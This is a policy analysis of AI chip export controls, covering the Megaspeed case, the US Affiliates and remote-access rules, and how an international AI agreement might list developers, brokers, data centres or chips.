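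An Entity List entry restricts an AI developer less than a server maker, which needs a steady supply of processors to have anything to sell. A developer can train models on chips it already owns and publish them without receiving any American goods. Until November 2026 it could also rent computing power abroad, which BIS did not consider an export. In a 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, BIS had concluded that providing cloud computing capacity fell outside the export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. A listed developer therefore had much less reason than a North Korean trading company to change its name.

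### Megaspeed's names and owners

Megaspeed changed its name, its owner and its business within a year. Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* traces the company to an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese games firm. *The Nvidia scandal highlights Singapore's role in chip smuggling*, an Arabic version of a Financial Times report by Walker, describes the later owners.

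| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The company starts as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese games company |
| March 2023 | It takes the name Megaspeed, and Huang Le Limited of the British Virgin Islands buys it; Alice Huang becomes a director |
| November 2023 | Swiftdata, a Singaporean company, buys it; Tan Yong Pong takes over from Huang |
| June 2024 | Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, lends it money through its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix, which pledges its whole business as security |
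| 23 November 2026 | Commerce adds Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, Apex and three other companies to the Entity List |

Huang Le is Alice Huang's Chinese name, but the owners of Huang Le Limited are not public. Tan, a Singaporean with close business ties to China, is the only director of both Swiftdata and Megaspeed. Megaspeed was not on any sanctions list when it dropped the name 7Road, so it was not trying to escape a listing. The new name makes the company's Chinese origins harder to see, but the company was also moving from games to data centres, which is an ordinary reason to change its name.

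Megaspeed's balance sheet grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion a year later. Shilov's early account, *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, put its spending on Nvidia processors at roughly $2 billion. Trade records cited by Scripps News show more than $4 billion in chips and equipment from Nvidia since March 2023. A Malaysian sister company bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China*. These totals measure different things and probably overlap, so they should not be added together.

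The company had little visible presence for its size. Its LinkedIn profile listed two to ten staff. When AFP reporters visited its Singapore office in November 2026, they found nobody there, and neighbours said they had seen no one for months. The registered address of Megaspeed (Thailand) was a two-desk office in a shared workspace in Bangkok, according to *Megaspeed*, an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express. North Korea's front companies looked much the same on paper, but so do many lawful holding companies, and Megaspeed's servers would have been in rented data centres anyway.

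### Allegations and findings about Megaspeed

US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China. Singapore's police are also investigating the company. American and Singaporean officials visited it and interviewed Alice Huang in 2025. None of the authorities has published a finding that Megaspeed broke export rules. In a joint statement in November 2026, the US Justice and Commerce departments promised to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

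Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it within six months and that there was no evidence of illicit transfers. It also says that Alice Huang left in August 2025.

The most detailed evidence is a set of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 that Reuters obtained. They record $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware subject to US restrictions, including transactions with Alibaba's subsidiary, according to Mint's *Inside Megaspeed’s $13.3 billion AI deals*. The approvals do not identify the final users of the computing power and contain no evidence that any hardware reached China.

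The alleged shipment of chips to China without a licence would have broken US export rules, but BIS had long treated the other alleged conduct, renting a Chinese company time on chips that stayed in Malaysia, as outside those rules. Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies to rent capacity in Southeast Asia, according to a person whom CNA did not name. That payment suggests a large rental business but does not show that chips were smuggled. Malaysian customs seized at least five illicit shipments of advanced chips in 2026, one of them in a container with a waybill for Shenzhen, but AFP's report does not connect them with Megaspeed.

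Megaspeed's customers and suppliers had reason to be careful long before it was listed. According to Walker, data-centre companies began cancelling contracts with Megaspeed once the investigations became known. Nvidia, which had made Megaspeed an official cloud partner, denied that the company had ties to China. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, asked publicly whether Nvidia had known its client and made a robust effort to avoid selling to "obviously pass-through shell companies". Nvidia has since formed an export control committee.

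Commerce listed Megaspeed after both an investigation and a scandal. In November 2026 the press reported that US officials suspected Alice Huang of spying for China, and that she had had a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. China called the spying accusation groundless, and Reuters said it could not verify either claim. Jensen Huang admitted to an affair, resigned and returned eleven days later, on the day of the listing. Bessent had complained on 13 November that Commerce had still not listed Megaspeed, and Senator Pete Ricketts asked afterwards why it had taken so long. The listing came about two years after the investigation began, close to the 21 months the UN took in the Yas Air case.

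Commerce gave similar grounds for listing Apex. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* reports that the department cited a "significant risk" that Apex was or could become involved in chip smuggling, but that the specific findings behind this claim are unclear. Alibaba called the listing erroneous, said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to use all legal avenues to challenge it.

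On the day of the listing, Malaysia advised its data centres to cut links with the blacklisted firms. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country would continue its own investigation, though Singapore had complained earlier that month that the Americans had given it only "limited" help despite repeated requests. Singaporean law does not forbid passing advanced chips to Chinese companies, according to Walker, so conduct that breaks US rules may not be an offence there.

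### Listed addresses

BIS can also list an address, in which case the licence requirement applies to any company that uses it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) of 8 October 2025 listed 26 companies and three addresses. An address entry is useful against registration agents, who can supply one client with a series of new companies at the same office, because it covers each new company without BIS having to know its name.

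In the Megaspeed case, such an entry could have covered several firms. Speedmatrix, MSFusion (another data-centre company) and Megaspeed International Sdn Bhd, a second Malaysian subsidiary, share a registered address in the state of Johor. A Johor data-centre supplier that screened the address would have had to stop and ask about all three.

The disadvantage of listing an address is that honest companies use the same registration agents. An address is also easy to change, as Inspur Electronic Information's short move shows. An address entry probably works best for a short time and against a busy agent, which would lose its honest clients too if it did not move.

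### The Affiliates Rule

Inspur's subsidiaries stayed off the list for up to two years because an entry covered only the company it named. On 29 September 2025 BIS put into force the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own 50 per cent or more. National Law Review describes how BIS counts the stakes:

- It adds the stakes of different listed parties together. If one owns 30 per cent of a company and another owns 20 per cent, the total is 50 and the rule covers the company. If the second owns 19 per cent, the total is 49 and it does not.
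- It counts indirect ownership through companies that the rule already covers. Suppose that a listed company owns half of firm A, and firm A owns half of firm B. The rule covers firm A, and so it covers firm B too, although the listed company's economic share of firm B is only a quarter.
- If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest ones generally apply.

The rule excludes American companies, whoever owns them, and applies to only some US blacklists. It would have covered Inspur's majority-owned subsidiaries as soon as the group was listed in 2023, but it would have covered Nettrix only if Sugon and other listed parties owned at least half of it.

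A company can avoid the rule by keeping its stake in another firm below the threshold. If the listed company in the example sold one percentage point of firm A, its stake would fall to 49 per cent, and both firm A and firm B would be outside the rule. This would be true even if the listed company still chose firm A's directors, because the rule depends on ownership, not control. The British sanctions test, which also depends on who appoints the board, would be harder to avoid but also harder for an exporter to apply.

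The seven companies that BIS listed in November 2026, named in Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*, show how far the Affiliates Rule would have reached through ownership. The last column of the table assumes that the rule had been in force and that BIS had listed only Megaspeed International.

| Other company listed | Reported link to Megaspeed International | Would the Affiliates Rule have covered it? |
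|---|---|---|
| Speedmatrix | Malaysian subsidiary | Yes, with a stake of 50 per cent or more |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) | Thai subsidiary | Yes, with a stake of 50 per cent or more |
| PT Megaspeed International | Affiliate | Depends on the stake |
| Swiftdata | Owner | No, because the rule covers what a listed party owns and not its owners |
| MSFusion | Common director; a Cayman Islands company owns it | Not on the published facts |
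| Apex | Lender, and a subsidiary of Alibaba | No |

MSFusion is the clearest example of the gap. Its director, Tan Yong Pong, is also the director of Megaspeed and Speedmatrix, and it has the same company secretary as the two Malaysian subsidiaries. But it denies any "equity relationship" with the group and says that the companies are independent. If that is true, the restrictions could have applied to it only if it had been listed under its own name. The shared director is fairly strong evidence of a connection, but the shared secretary is weaker evidence because the companies may simply have hired the same one.

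The table also shows that listing Swiftdata alone could have achieved more than listing Megaspeed alone, because the Affiliates Rule would then have covered Megaspeed and everything it owned. Megaspeed International Sdn Bhd is not among the seven names in Yeni Şafak's account. A screening program would almost certainly flag it because its name resembles Megaspeed's. But the Affiliates Rule is not currently in force, so it is less clear whether a supplier legally needs a licence to sell to the company, unless its parent's entry mentions it.

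### The rule's suspension

The Affiliates Rule was in force for 42 days before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended export controls on rare earth minerals. In September 2026 Bessent announced that the truce would continue until 10 January 2027, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to the same date. The notice gives no reason. Crowell & Moring points out in *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) that the rule has not been repealed and that BIS can bring it back without further notice.

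Such a rule is valuable in a negotiation because suspending it benefits the subsidiaries of every listed company at once, whereas BIS helps only one company by dropping a single name from a list. National Law Review expects the Affiliates Rule to remain a bargaining tool that could be suspended again, suddenly reinstated or used against particular parties. An exporter with a two-year contract cannot know which customers it will be able to supply when the contract ends.

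When the rule applies, the US government's combined screening list will no longer be complete, because it contains only named parties. Exporters will have to find out who owns their customers. If an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of a foreign customer but not how much, it must find out, get a licence or confirm that an exception applies before shipping. Crowell & Moring says that this duty continues during the suspension, but National Law Review presents it as something to prepare for by January. Either way, the duty starts only when the exporter knows of a listed owner, and a supplier may never learn of one if its customer's shares belong to an anonymous Cayman firm.

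### Renting chips from abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a different approach to compute brokers in a rule that has applied since 19 November 2026. The rule controls remote access, which means using the computing power of chips in someone else's data centre without receiving the chips. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around its restrictions.

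The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that remote access to data centres abroad would provide about 24 per cent of China's computing capacity by the end of the year, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. About three-quarters of that would come from Southeast Asia. The institute forecast that the share would reach 31 per cent by the end of 2027, but this would need revising if the new rule works.

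The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to give certain customers a large amount of computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), those customers are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule covers these companies whatever they are called and wherever they are registered.

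"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a US measure of computing power. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A Chinese company that rented 500 such chips in one data centre would stay below the limit. If it rented 500 more in a second data centre, it would exceed the limit only if the two sites shared resources and workloads as a single system. A customer could therefore try to stay under the limit by spreading its work over unconnected sites, though training one large model across them would be slow and difficult.

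Several of the rule's details target intermediaries. It counts computing power that reaches a Chinese company through a middleman, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It also applies if a data centre gets chips for permitted customers and later starts serving restricted ones. Exporters must obtain records showing how the data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them, and must treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign. According to the same note, BIS can tell a company that a particular shipment needs a licence because of the risk of diversion, which lets BIS act on intelligence without publishing a name.

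Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, are exempt.

Separately, the rule requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS said present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. A rule based on destination needs no information about a buyer's owners, but it also delays honest companies in the five countries. It has to depend on where the chips go, not where they are billed, because many Asian companies order through Singapore offices. According to Walker, Nvidia billed 18 per cent of its revenue to Singapore in its 2025 financial year, but only 2 per cent came from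 chips that entered the country.

### What the headquarters test can and cannot catch

Apex has its headquarters in Singapore, but its ultimate parent, Alibaba, has its headquarters in China. If Apex now wanted to rent more than the permitted amount of computing power, the data centre's chip suppliers would therefore need a licence, whether or not Apex was on the Entity List. The same would apply if Alibaba set up another subsidiary under a different name, in Malaysia for example. The rule would therefore have covered a large rental by Apex from Megaspeed, as long as the supplier knew who the customer was.

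Megaspeed is much harder to classify. Its known parent, Swiftdata, is Singaporean, and so is its director. From March to November 2023 its owner was a British Virgin Islands company with undisclosed shareholders. If a Chinese citizen privately owned such a company, its ultimate parent company might still be in the Virgin Islands, so the headquarters test alone might not treat it as Chinese. The customer checks, which cover ownership and control, could still raise a warning, but they would rely on answers from the data centre's customer, who might have reasons to give incomplete ones.

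BIS's legal power to regulate rentals is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) argues that the rule appears to extend the bureau's authority from chip exports to a service that companies outside the United States provide. BIS had earlier supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law to do this. A data-centre operator could cite that history in court. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

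Enforcement depends on governments and companies abroad. BIS has said that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or Entity List entries, according to The Vanguard USA. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Power use is a useful check because a data centre that reports few chips but uses a lot of electricity may have undeclared chips, regardless of which company's name is on the lease.

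## What an international AI agreement could list

No treaty yet limits AI development. One could list companies, people, data centres, individual chips or whole countries, and some of these can change their identity far more easily than others. The table compares seven possible targets. Its times and costs are inferences from the North Korean, Iranian and American cases, since nobody has tried to enforce an international list of this kind.

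| Target | Changing its identity | Who could notice | How the listing would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A new name takes weeks; moving staff, models and data centres to a new firm takes months and costs a great deal | Customers, former staff, power companies, intelligence services | It rents chips through unlisted brokers, or its government protects it |
| Broker | A new company takes days or weeks and costs little | Chip sellers, data-centre landlords, lenders | A successor takes over its chips and contracts |
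| Parent company | Slow for a large group, but it can sell part of a stake in weeks | Company registers and auditors, unless the shares are in a secretive jurisdiction | Its stake falls below the threshold, or a nominee holds the shares |
| Person | A new passport takes months; date of birth and reputation stay the same | Employers, colleagues, border officers | Somebody else signs the papers |
| Data centre | A new name or operator takes days; a new site takes a year or more | Power companies, inspectors, analysts with satellite images | Its chips or customers move to another site |
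| Chip, by serial number | Cheap if the number is only on a label, hard if the maker builds it into the circuits | The owner, and inspectors with access to the chip | Nobody registers the chip, or it disappears |
| State | Practically impossible | Everyone | The state accepts the cost, or other states ignore the listing |

A chip's serial number seems to be the closest equivalent to a ship's IMO number, but a port official can read an IMO number off the hull. Chips sit inside servers in locked buildings, so a chip register has to rely on owners' reports, inspections or signals from the chips. A listed data centre is easier to check, and it is harder to abandon than a registration agent's office because it has its own electrical substation.

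If an agreement lists a state instead of a company, the company can't escape the restrictions by changing its name. But the restrictions also fall on local firms that have broken no rule, so other governments may hesitate to impose them over one company's conduct.

### Why a new name would not hide a developer

A large developer depends on people whom others in the industry know. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. The estimate starts from 2,708 contributors to six companies' models and allows for companies that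 publish no such figures. It is rough because contributor lists include people with minor roles and the figures date from 2025. The group that matters most may be much smaller, since Amazon's head of research on general AI said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the money to develop a leading model.

If a listed developer closed and several hundred of its staff joined a new company, their former colleagues and competitors would probably know within weeks. A developer that sells its models also has to announce itself to customers, and anyone checking on the company could read the same announcements.

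The chips are also conspicuous in large numbers. An H100, the Nvidia chip that Scher and colleagues use as their unit, draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues consider a site of that size easy to find and one with 10,000 chips probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. These judgements are untested, but the companies in the UN panels' reports had nothing comparable to hide.

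Recognizing a new company does not settle whether the listing covers it, as the case of Sugon and Nettrix showed. An agreement would need a rule for successors, such as one that covers a company that takes over most of a listed developer's research staff or its models. The rule would need an exception for people who leave for ordinary reasons, or it would punish them for having worked there.

### Rented chips and protective governments

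A developer can also rent a large site instead of having its own. How much this matters depends on what the agreement bans. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. They calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach that total, or about 11,700 days for a single chip. The table applies their rate to other numbers of chips and to a limit 100 times higher.

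| H100 chips working together | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 5,000 | 2.3 days | 7.7 months |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

Real runs would take longer, because the rate is optimistic and large groups of chips lose time exchanging data. But a broker with 1,000 chips could still break the stricter limit within weeks, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone would find a site that small. To break the looser limit, a developer would need a much larger broker, which is easier to detect. An agreement with a strict limit therefore has to deal with far more brokers, including the small ones that can change their names most easily.

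American legislators are already concerned about rented chips. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the White House added provisions to it on Chinese access to American chips through overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

A developer with its government's support does not need to hide, because the government can provide electricity, bank accounts and customers at home. A listing could still cut the developer off from foreign chips, but it would do less damage as the country's own chips improved. Scher and colleagues note that China already has an emerging domestic supply chain.

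An agreement could probably name large developers without the list quickly going out of date, but naming them would likely achieve little unless other rules cover the brokers who might serve them.

### A broker with 5,000 chips

Those rules would have to cover cases like this hypothetical one. Broker A owns 5,000 H100s in one data centre and rents them to a developer that an agreement bars from large training runs. On 1 March the agreement's committee lists Broker A and freezes its assets. On 1 April the same owner registers Broker B in another country, and Broker B takes over the chips, the lease and the customer.

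Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, which puts the 5,000 chips at about $156 million. Registering Broker B might cost a few thousand dollars, so the owner would give up the name long before giving up the hardware.

With only a **name list**, suppliers and customers who check it have to refuse Broker A throughout March, and the chips may stand idle. From 1 April, Broker B matches no name on the list. If the committee takes about three months to list Broker B, as the UN did with Chonmyong Shipping, the chips could do enough work for 39 training runs at the draft treaty's limit by 1 July. The owner could then register Broker C.

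The freeze makes the takeover itself a violation, but a landlord or bank that checked only the name list would not know of it.

An **ownership rule** might cover Broker B from its first day, depending on who holds the shares.

- If Broker A itself holds at least half of the shares, the rule covers Broker B.
- If the owner holds both companies directly, they are sisters, and the rule does not reach from one to the other. The committee could have prevented this by listing the owner on 1 March as well.
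- If a friend or a registration agent holds the shares in Broker B, the rule fails unless someone can prove who is really in control.

A **chip register** would list the hardware itself. Under the draft treaty, each state must declare every group of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, with the location and, where available, the serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before any transfer. The treaty's technical body must approve each transfer. If the owner gave notice on the day Broker B was formed, the chips could not lawfully be transferred before 15 April, and the register would show that they came from a listed company.

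If the owner said nothing, the register would still list 5,000 chips under Broker A's name. An inspector who found Broker B's contracts at the site would see the discrepancy at once. Without an inspection, the next update might reveal it up to 90 days later, if someone reported honestly. The draft's wording on transfers mentions routing, custody and receipt, so its drafters seem to have had physical movement in mind. It would need to state that selling chips without moving them also counts as a transfer.

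The owner could instead move the chips to a secret site. The register would then show which 5,000 were missing but not where they were. Or the owner could split them into groups of 16 or fewer, which would take at least 313 sites. The draft forbids splitting up chips to avoid registration, and groups that small, without fast connections between them, would be of little use for a large training run.

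A **licence** requirement would change a new company's position most. Under a name list, a company may trade until someone lists it, so being unknown is an advantage, whereas a licensing rule would bar it from trading until a regulator approved it. Broker B would have to apply, explain where its chips had come from and wait. The weak point is the regulator, because the owner would look for a country whose regulator asked few questions.

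### What existing proposals would name

The licence in the example comes from *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which suggests that states should license both AI firms that train large models and operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 chips. Operators could not provide computing power to unlicensed AI firms and would have to account for all the chips they had bought. An owner could avoid a simple threshold by putting 1,000 chips in each of five buildings, so the paper suggests that regulators might also consider how close together and how well connected the chips are.

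Company names would appear only in these national licensing systems. At the international level, a new organization would certify states, "not firms or AI projects". It would check that a state had adopted the agreed standards and could enforce them. Certified states could refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and refuse to sell those states chips. Trager and colleagues borrow this approach from civil aviation, where the US regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country's safety oversight falls short of international standards.

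This relieves the international body of tracking company names and gives the job to governments, which can check their own company registers and inspect local data centres. Governments would also have a reason to do so, since the whole country could lose its access to chips if its regulator were careless. Keeping that penalty proportionate would be difficult. After a case like Megaspeed's, the international body would have to decide whether one suspected broker justified withdrawing a country's certificate, and it might well prefer to wait.

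The draft by Scher and colleagues also puts its duties on states. Each must prevent prohibited training by anyone within its jurisdiction, and its members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement. It contains no list of companies, but several of its articles would lead to one in practice:

- Members may respond to violations by "a State or other actor" with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. To freeze a company's assets or bar a person from entry, a government has to name them.
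- American and Chinese auditors would work inside selected high-risk organizations, including former AI research groups. Someone would have to select these and keep the selection up to date as they changed names.
- Officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics and might monitor their employment. This would follow people from one company to the next, so it could reveal a successor that had registered under an unfamiliar name.

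The draft does not say how anyone would correct these names or appeal a listing. The UN lists show that corrections and appeals both matter, particularly for researchers whose only connection with a restricted topic is a former job.

Registering chips has wider support. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a register of owners with unique hardware identifiers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. In its first phase, producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of the most advanced chips, so brokers would have to report their own resales. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), rate a register of chip owners and locations as highly feasible within a year. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*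 (2025), would also record each chip's ownership history and declared use, but they warn that the system could become symbolic without routine checks.

A register that started with newly made chips would have a serious gap, because it would leave out chips that have already been smuggled. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and Scher and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million. The present owners of these chips have little reason to declare them, so the draft treaty requires states to find existing chips as well.

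### Checking where a chip is

A register has to be checked, and one possible check needs no inspector. Scher and Thiergart describe servers in known places that send a chip a signal and time its reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer unless someone copies the chip's secret key and answers from nearer the server.

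The United States may soon require some means of verifying where exported AI chips are, under the Chip Security Act. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an industry group to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed it.

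The act may not lead to location signals. In the post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, examines the text that a House committee passed in March. The text would let the Commerce Department choose from several methods, including periodic audits, and give it up to a year to impose one. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence first. This is a fair criticism of audits on a fixed schedule, but the text does not prevent the department from making surprise visits.

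Location signals would not have helped with Broker B, because its chips never moved. A chip can be exactly where the register says and still be used by a banned developer. To detect this, someone would have to look at contracts, payments and the work the chips are doing.

### The veto

Given the Russian and Chinese vetoes over the UN panels, those states would probably also block AI listings in the Security Council, at least for the companies that matter most. The United States and China lead in developing AI, both have a veto, and neither is likely to let the Council list one of its own leading developers. A small broker in a country without a veto would be easier to list, unless a Council member protected its customers. The list would mostly contain firms from less powerful countries, whose governments would have good reason to call it unfair.

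A separate treaty could avoid the Security Council but might still give some members a veto. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would at first be the only members of the governing council. It would act by consensus, and either country could overrule the technical body. A challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice, would also need consensus, so either country could block one on its own territory. The draft partly compensates by requiring the technical body to pass everything it learns to both governments, so neither could hide from the other what inspectors found at declared sites.

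Trager and colleagues expect the permanent members to agree less about AI than about atomic power or aviation, and they leave open whether the organization they propose should belong to the UN. They argue that it needs no special treaty powers, because each state would enforce the standards through its own trade law. A group of willing states could begin without Russia or China, as the eleven governments that took over the monitoring of North Korea did. But this would leave out China, where some of the most important AI developers are.

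The stronger answer to the sceptic is that a chip register already in force still applies when governments cannot agree. Deadlock over whether to list Broker B leaves it free to trade, but under the register it would still have to register its chips. If one government vetoes a transfer from Broker A, the transfer is blocked and the restriction stays in place. The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran worked in the same way. Trager and colleagues build this default into certification by making trade restrictions a condition of membership, so that states would have to act together to avoid enforcing them. They admit that if one major market left, others could follow.

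A listing committee could copy one procedure from the draft treaty. The head of the technical body may tighten certain technical limits immediately if delay would be dangerous, and the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it. This power does not cover naming companies. If it did, the head could have listed Broker B on 1 April, and a single objection would have ended the listing on 1 May. That would still be better than waiting three months for a first decision, but the owner of Broker B needed only a month to replace Broker A.
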